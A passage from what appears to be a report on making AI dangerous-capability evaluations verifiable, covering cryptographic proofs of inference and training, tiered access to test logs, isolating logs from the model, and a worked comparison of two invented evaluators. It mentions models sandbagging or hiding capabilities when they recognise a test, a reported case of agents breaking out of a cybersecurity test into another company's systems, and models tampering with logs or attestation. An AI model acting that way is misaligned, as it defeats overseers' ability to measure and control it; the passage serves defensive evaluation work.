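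Checking only random parts of the computation takes far less time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), this took milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while zkLLM took 388 seconds. The proof was larger (3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes), and the guarantee is weaker. Song's system also checks random parts, and with its default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes about 6.6 times as many checks.

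### Proofs of training

An evaluator that claims to have fine-tuned a model may need to show that the training happened. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does, took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Proving the operations the method covers took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample.

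Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use almost 10,000 times as much text as that sample. Proving all of it at the largest model's rate would take about two weeks, so spot checks are more realistic.

Training inside secure hardware adds less overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% for models with just over 40 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The evaluator can also save copies of the weights during training and publish a hash of each one. A reviewer then picks two neighbouring copies and repeats the training between them. If the hardware, software and settings are the same, the result should match the later copy. This requires no new mathematics, but the reviewer needs access to the model and the training data.

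### A real computation can be a poor test

These methods prove only that a computation took place, not that it was a sensible attempt to find the capability. Even if the AISI team that trained the model Oak on programming tasks had proved every step of that training, it would still have missed Oak's hidden hacking skill.

Outside tools are a particular weakness, because Song explicitly excludes the truth of their outputs from what the proofs cover. If a faulty server answers every command with an error message, the proof will still be valid, because it shows only that the model produced the recorded responses to those messages. The proofs also don't cover a model that cuts its own reasoning short, so they can't rule out sandbagging.

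A proof is more useful if it also covers a known-answer check. An enclave could attest that the same scaffold, identified by its hash, found a planted ability in one model and found nothing in the model under test. Using many tokens would not be enough to get that attestation, because the scaffold has to work at least once.

When an outside evaluator does the testing, hashes and an independent bill already catch most dropped or invented runs. The resource-intensive proofs are most worthwhile when a developer tests its own model, because nobody else has a count of the runs to compare with the developer's.

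### Who may read the logs

Transcripts may contain working attack programs or steps towards a weapon, so the evaluator can't publish them in full, but it can give different readers different parts.

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of runs, token limits, dates, causes of failure and all the hashes |
| Regulators and approved reviewers | Bills, notes and randomly chosen transcripts, with dangerous passages removed |
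| A few vetted specialists | Complete transcripts, in a supervised room |

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use when they let outsiders see sensitive material, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, staff screening, and records of who opened which file. The paper discusses evaluators' access to models and company information, but the same safeguards would work for test logs. The developer's access should also be restricted, since complete transcripts would reveal an outside evaluator's private tasks.

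An evaluator who can remove passages could cheat by cutting an embarrassing success and calling it dangerous. To prevent this, the evaluator can hash every message in a transcript separately, again with a random string added, and leave the hash in place of any message it removes. Reviewers can then confirm that the rest is unchanged, and a specialist with the full text can check whether the missing messages were dangerous. At least one complete copy has to remain in secure storage, since nobody can recover a message from its hash.

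### Keeping the logs away from the model

METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems the month before. A model that can get out of its test environment may also be able to access the logs of what it did there, so they have to be kept somewhere it can't get to.

The software that writes the log should run outside the model's environment, under an account the model can't use. It should send each entry immediately to a separate machine, over a connection that allows new entries but no edits or deletions. The model should not be able to read the log either, because it might learn how the evaluator is scoring it. The reviewer can also compare the log with token counts from the developer's servers and a record of traffic leaving the test network.

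Trask and colleagues speculate that secure hardware could help here. If a model changed its scaffold, weights or test environment, the software would no longer match the attested hash and the machine would stop. They have not tested this. Asad and Grunseid describe attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a model that took over a running program might not change the hash.

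AI agents that help with elicitation need the same restrictions, especially if one is a copy of the model under test. Such an agent may need to read old transcripts to improve a scaffold, but it can use copies of them. It should have no access to the final runs.

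## Weighing a complete record, with a worked case

A reader with a complete effort record still has to decide how much weight to give each part. The table ranks the signals by how closely they track the chance of finding the capability, how hard they are to fake, who can confirm them, and whether they remain informative once evaluators know readers look for them. A dagger (†) marks a grade that rests mainly on judgement. The other grades rest on experiments, cases or calculations.

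| Signal | Tracks the chance of finding the capability | Cost of faking | Who can confirm it | Survives as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team found abilities that someone else planted | Closely† | High† | Whoever planted them | Mostly† |
| Few spurious failures in runs the reader picked | Closely | High | Any reader of the transcripts | Mostly† |
| A model version that doesn't refuse | Closely | High† | The developer, plus a count of refusals | Mostly† |
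| Fine-tuning on suitable examples, with scores before and after | Closely | Medium† | Anyone who can rerun the trained model | Partly |
| A flat capability curve, with the reason each run stopped | Fairly well | Medium | Any reader of the logs | Partly |
| A scaffold history with practice scores | Fairly well | Medium | Anyone who can rerun old versions | Partly† |
| A published score reproduced on an older model | Fairly well† | Medium† | Anyone with that model and the tasks | Partly† |
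| The team's past results | Fairly well† | High† | Anyone, if the reports are public | Mostly† |
| Token limit on the failed tasks | Up to a point | Low | Whoever bills for the model | No |
| Runs per task | Up to a point | Low | Whoever bills for the model | No |
| Hours spent on the failed tasks | Up to a point | Low | Often only the evaluator | No |
| Testers' qualifications | Weakly† | Medium† | The people named | Partly† |
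| Days of access | Weakly† | Low | The developer | No† |
| Total tokens | Weakly | Low | Whoever bills for the model | No |

Spurious failures rank high because they can distort a score so much. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions and official answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. This signal should also remain useful when testers try to improve it, because the simplest way to have few spurious failures is to repair them.

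Refusals can hide even more. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on biological questions until further training stopped it from refusing. Giving planted abilities the top grade is a judgement, based on the fact that finding one requires the whole procedure to work. Nobody has measured whether teams that find planted abilities also find real ones.

Fine-tuning tracks the chance closely only if the examples suit the task, as the team discovered when it trained the model Oak on general programming. Jang and colleagues point out that a developer has a stronger safety case if a capability doesn't appear even after reward-based training, but that a model which recognises the purpose of the training may hide what it can do. The grade for a scaffold history is based on the experiment in which final scores closely followed practice scores but had little relation to the number of revisions.

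Token and run counts matter until each run has enough tokens to finish the task and there are enough runs to catch a rare success. After that, they are mostly easy to inflate. The grades for hours are based on evidence from medicine, where doctors who took longer found more growths but requiring a minimum time did not help.

Choices of prompts and settings are hard to judge from outside. Vaccaro (2026), who proposes a preregistration form for experiments with AI agents, argues that such experiments are so cheap to repeat that researchers can easily exploit these choices, and that others can hardly detect it. Filing a plan in advance makes several of the signals in the table harder to fake, though the plan is not itself evidence of effort.

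### Two evaluators, one model

In this invented case, evaluators A and B test the same model on the same 40 hacking tasks. Each task gives partial credit for completed steps, and the developer treats an average score of 50% as dangerous. Both evaluators report that the model stayed below the threshold.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 40 | 5 |
| Token limit per run | 2 million | 10 million |
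| Tokens allowed in total | 3.2 billion | 2 billion |
| Score at half the limit | 20% | 38.0% |
| Score at the limit | 26% | 38.2% |
| Growth per tenfold increase in tokens | about 20 points | about 0.7 points |

A's result is less reassuring than it looks from its lower score, eight times as many runs and 60% more tokens, because the score gained six points when the budget last doubled. Four more doublings at that rate would add 24 points and bring the model to the threshold at 32 million tokens per run. AISI paid about $10 on average for cyber runs with a higher limit than that, so an attacker could easily afford it. The growth might slow down first, but A has no data above 2 million tokens to show that it does.

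A's extra runs also add less than they seem to. Kaur uses a standard correction for correlated trials, which divides their number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same task. If *ρ* is 0.5, because the model tends to solve a task repeatedly or not at all, A's 1,600 runs are equivalent to about 78 independent runs and B's 200 to about 67.

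That comparison concerns hacking tasks in general. On any single task that the model never solved, A's evidence is more precise, since 40 failures put the success rate below about 7%, while five failures only put it below 45%. But A's figure applies only to runs of 2 million tokens, which may be too short to finish the task.

### Testing B's plateau

B's negative result depends on whether its curve is really flat. The rise from 38.0% to 38.2% amounts to less than half a success in 200 runs, so the true rise could be larger. Even if none of the 200 runs succeeded in the second half of the budget, the true share of late successes could be about 1.5%, or 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. At that rate, the model would still need more than 2 billion tokens per run to reach the threshold.

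In B's logs, the score at 2 million tokens was 27%, close to A's 26%. It rose another 11 points by 5 million tokens and barely rose after that. Either the model had solved nearly everything it could, or something in the set-up was holding it back.

The reviewer starts with the 140 runs in which the model did not finish the task, none of which ended at a turn or time limit. The reviewer picks 30 at random and looks for the signs that Dubois and colleagues list for separating faults in the environment, such as timeouts, from the agent's own errors, such as syntax errors. None of the 30 failures is spurious, so at most about 9.5% of the 140, or 13 runs, are. Even if repairs turned all 13 into full successes, the score would rise by only 6.5 points and stay below 45%.

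The tool logs come next. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) offers a scale from 0, if the tools worked throughout, to 3, if the agent failed because a required tool was missing. A run gets a 2 if the agent hit a clear tool failure but worked around it. In B's test, 6% of tool calls returned errors, and no run in the sample scored above 2.

B also used its set-up to run last year's model on a set of public hacking tasks. The model scored 44%, and the best published score is 46%, so the difference could easily be chance. On this evidence, B's plateau looks real.

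A single tool fault in the logs could overturn that conclusion. B's scaffold shortens long conversations, so the model saves passwords and plans in a notes file. Suppose that once the file passed a certain size, usually after about 4 million tokens, every attempt to read it returned a blank page. The tool reported no error, so the error count stayed low. The reviewer saw the model repeating old steps and attributed this to poor reasoning. The older model passed its check because the public tasks were too short for its notes to reach that size.

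B repairs the file and repeats the test. The score is now 41% at 5 million tokens and 47% at 10 million. At that rate of 6 points per doubling, the model would reach 50% at about 14 million tokens. So although B's totals were accurate, its original result was no better than A's as evidence of an upper limit.

### Combining the signals

In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the evaluator was equally likely to be diligent or perfunctory, and a negative result left a 14.6% chance that the model had the capability. Suppose a large token total has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning that diligent evaluators are 1.5 times as likely as perfunctory ones to report it, and that many runs, long hours and many days of access each have the same ratio.

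Multiplying the four signals' ratios gives about 5, which would lower the chance to 7.9%. This is valid only if, among equally diligent evaluators, one signal doesn't make another more likely. But a team with a large budget will probably have all four, whether or not anyone reads a transcript. If the budget fully explains the signals, the four together are worth no more than one, and the chance falls only to 12.7%.

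Tokens, runs, hours and days should therefore count as one group. Transcripts picked by the reader and an ability planted by a third party are closer to independent evidence, because a large budget alone doesn't produce good results on either.

A failed check can outweigh all the totals. Suppose 5% of diligent evaluators and 50% of perfunctory ones leave a serious tool fault in the final test, so that finding such a fault has a likelihood ratio of one-tenth. Even if the reader wrongly gives the four totals full credit, the chance that the model has the capability rises to 17.6%, which is higher than before the reader saw any of the record.

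This calculation treats the fault only as a sign of carelessness. If the task was impossible without the tool, the test could not have found the capability, however careful the team was. The reader should then return to the original estimate of 30%. Kaur makes a related point about sandbagging. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognises a test, every result depends on that strategy, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't remove that dependence.

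Faults this serious occur in professional work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found leaked test examples in an official scaffold after finishing its evaluations, and removed that scaffold's results. In the airline test, half the tasks were faulty. If ten of B's 40 tasks had been impossible, its 38.2% score would have been 51% on the other 30, which is above the danger threshold.

A reader should therefore look for faults that could invalidate the test before giving credit for effort. If there are none, the next step is to check whether each run had enough compute and whether the curve had flattened. The totals come last and are mainly useful for spotting a test that was too small.

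### What a reader may conclude

The wording of a conclusion should match the record behind it. Each row in this table requires everything in the rows above it.

| Wording | What the record must also contain |
|---|---|
| "Not found at this effort" | The model version, tools, token limit and number of runs |
| "Not found, and more tokens in this set-up are unlikely to help" | A flat curve, the reasons runs stopped, and no serious faults in the failed runs or tool logs |
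| "Not found by a method that usually finds such abilities" | The method's success rate on planted abilities of similar difficulty |
| "Unlikely for actors with these resources" | A description of the actors, and elicitation at least as strong as theirs |

A's record supports only the first wording, and the report should add that the score was still rising. B's record would support the second wording if the notes file had worked. Neither evaluator looked for planted abilities, so neither record supports a stronger wording, and no record in the table supports "the model cannot do this".

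The last wording needs figures. Stelling and colleagues found that one developer's framework clearly linked elicitation to attackers' resources, but they wanted more detail on the resources it assumed. A useful conclusion might be "unlikely for a group with $5,000 for computing, one skilled programmer and three months, using the released model". If the group could also steal or download the weights, the evaluator would have to fine-tune the model before using this wording.

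Readers also need to know how thoroughly anyone checked the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a limited audit lasting a few weeks to continuous verification. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At the second level, which takes months, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests. A report of "not found at this effort" is therefore weaker when it rests only on the evaluator's logs than when an outsider has rerun 20 of the failures.

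Whether a conclusion is strong enough to justify a release depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur derives a simple rule by comparing the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the release would be 100 times as harmful, the developer should release the model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. In the earlier calculation, the diligent evaluator's negative result left a 4.1% chance of danger, which is low enough only if a dangerous release is no more than about 23 times as harmful as a delay. For a possible biological weapon, one good negative result would not be enough, so the developer would also need strong safeguards or other evidence.

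### The smallest record worth asking for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first. The list below is one answer. Its costs are rough estimates for a test the size of B's, based on AISI's prices for long runs and automated transcript reading.

| Item | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| A one-page plan with a timestamp from before the final test | 2 hours |
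| A table of all runs, with the task, model version, token limit, tokens used, score and reason for stopping | 3 hours |
| A usage total from whoever bills for the model | 1 hour |
| A list of changes to the set-up, with practice scores | 4 hours |
| The cause of each failure, and 30 failed transcripts that the reader picks | 12 hours and about $65 |
| A tool log with the number of calls, the errors and some sample outputs | 2 hours |
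| The set-up's score on an older model | 10 hours and about $400 |
| The dates and kinds of access, any refusals, the hours worked and the name of the person who decided to stop | 2 hours |

This comes to 36 hours and less than $500. For the six researchers in McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, who worked about 1,920 hours in all, the record would add about 2% to the work. For one tester with three days of access, the record would take longer than the test, although the tester can do some of that work before or after the access period.

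An evaluator who can't afford the whole list should start with the table of runs and the failed transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of logs closely is worth more than extra runs and usually costs less. In the invented case, A could have done 10 runs per task instead of 40 and spent the savings on longer runs and reading the failures.

The list leaves out planted abilities and fine-tuning because they can take weeks and often need the developer's help. A reader should still ask for both when a decision with severe consequences depends on the result.

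### Will evaluators just tick the boxes?

Any list like this can become a form that people fill in without thinking. The lists also tend to grow. Kaur's reporting template has 22 rows for each type of harm, and the standard by McCaslin and colleagues has 28 criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. If a team spends its last two days completing a form instead of reading transcripts, it might miss the broken notes file.

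This is a good reason to keep the list short and not to award points for each item. With a points system, B could have made up for a broken tool with a well-written plan and a large token total. It is also a good reason to let the reader choose part of the evidence. B can prepare a neat summary of its failures, but it can't know which 30 transcripts the reader will ask to see or which old version of the scaffold they will ask to rerun. Changing these requests from one test to the next makes them harder to prepare for.

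Without a list, though, readers may not notice what is missing. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Evaluators already have both numbers when they finish a test and can publish them in a few minutes.

Evaluators should also be able to leave an item blank and explain why. A team with two days of access may not have had time to test an older model, and a reader can allow for that. If the form requires an entry, the team may run an easy check that gives the reader no useful information.
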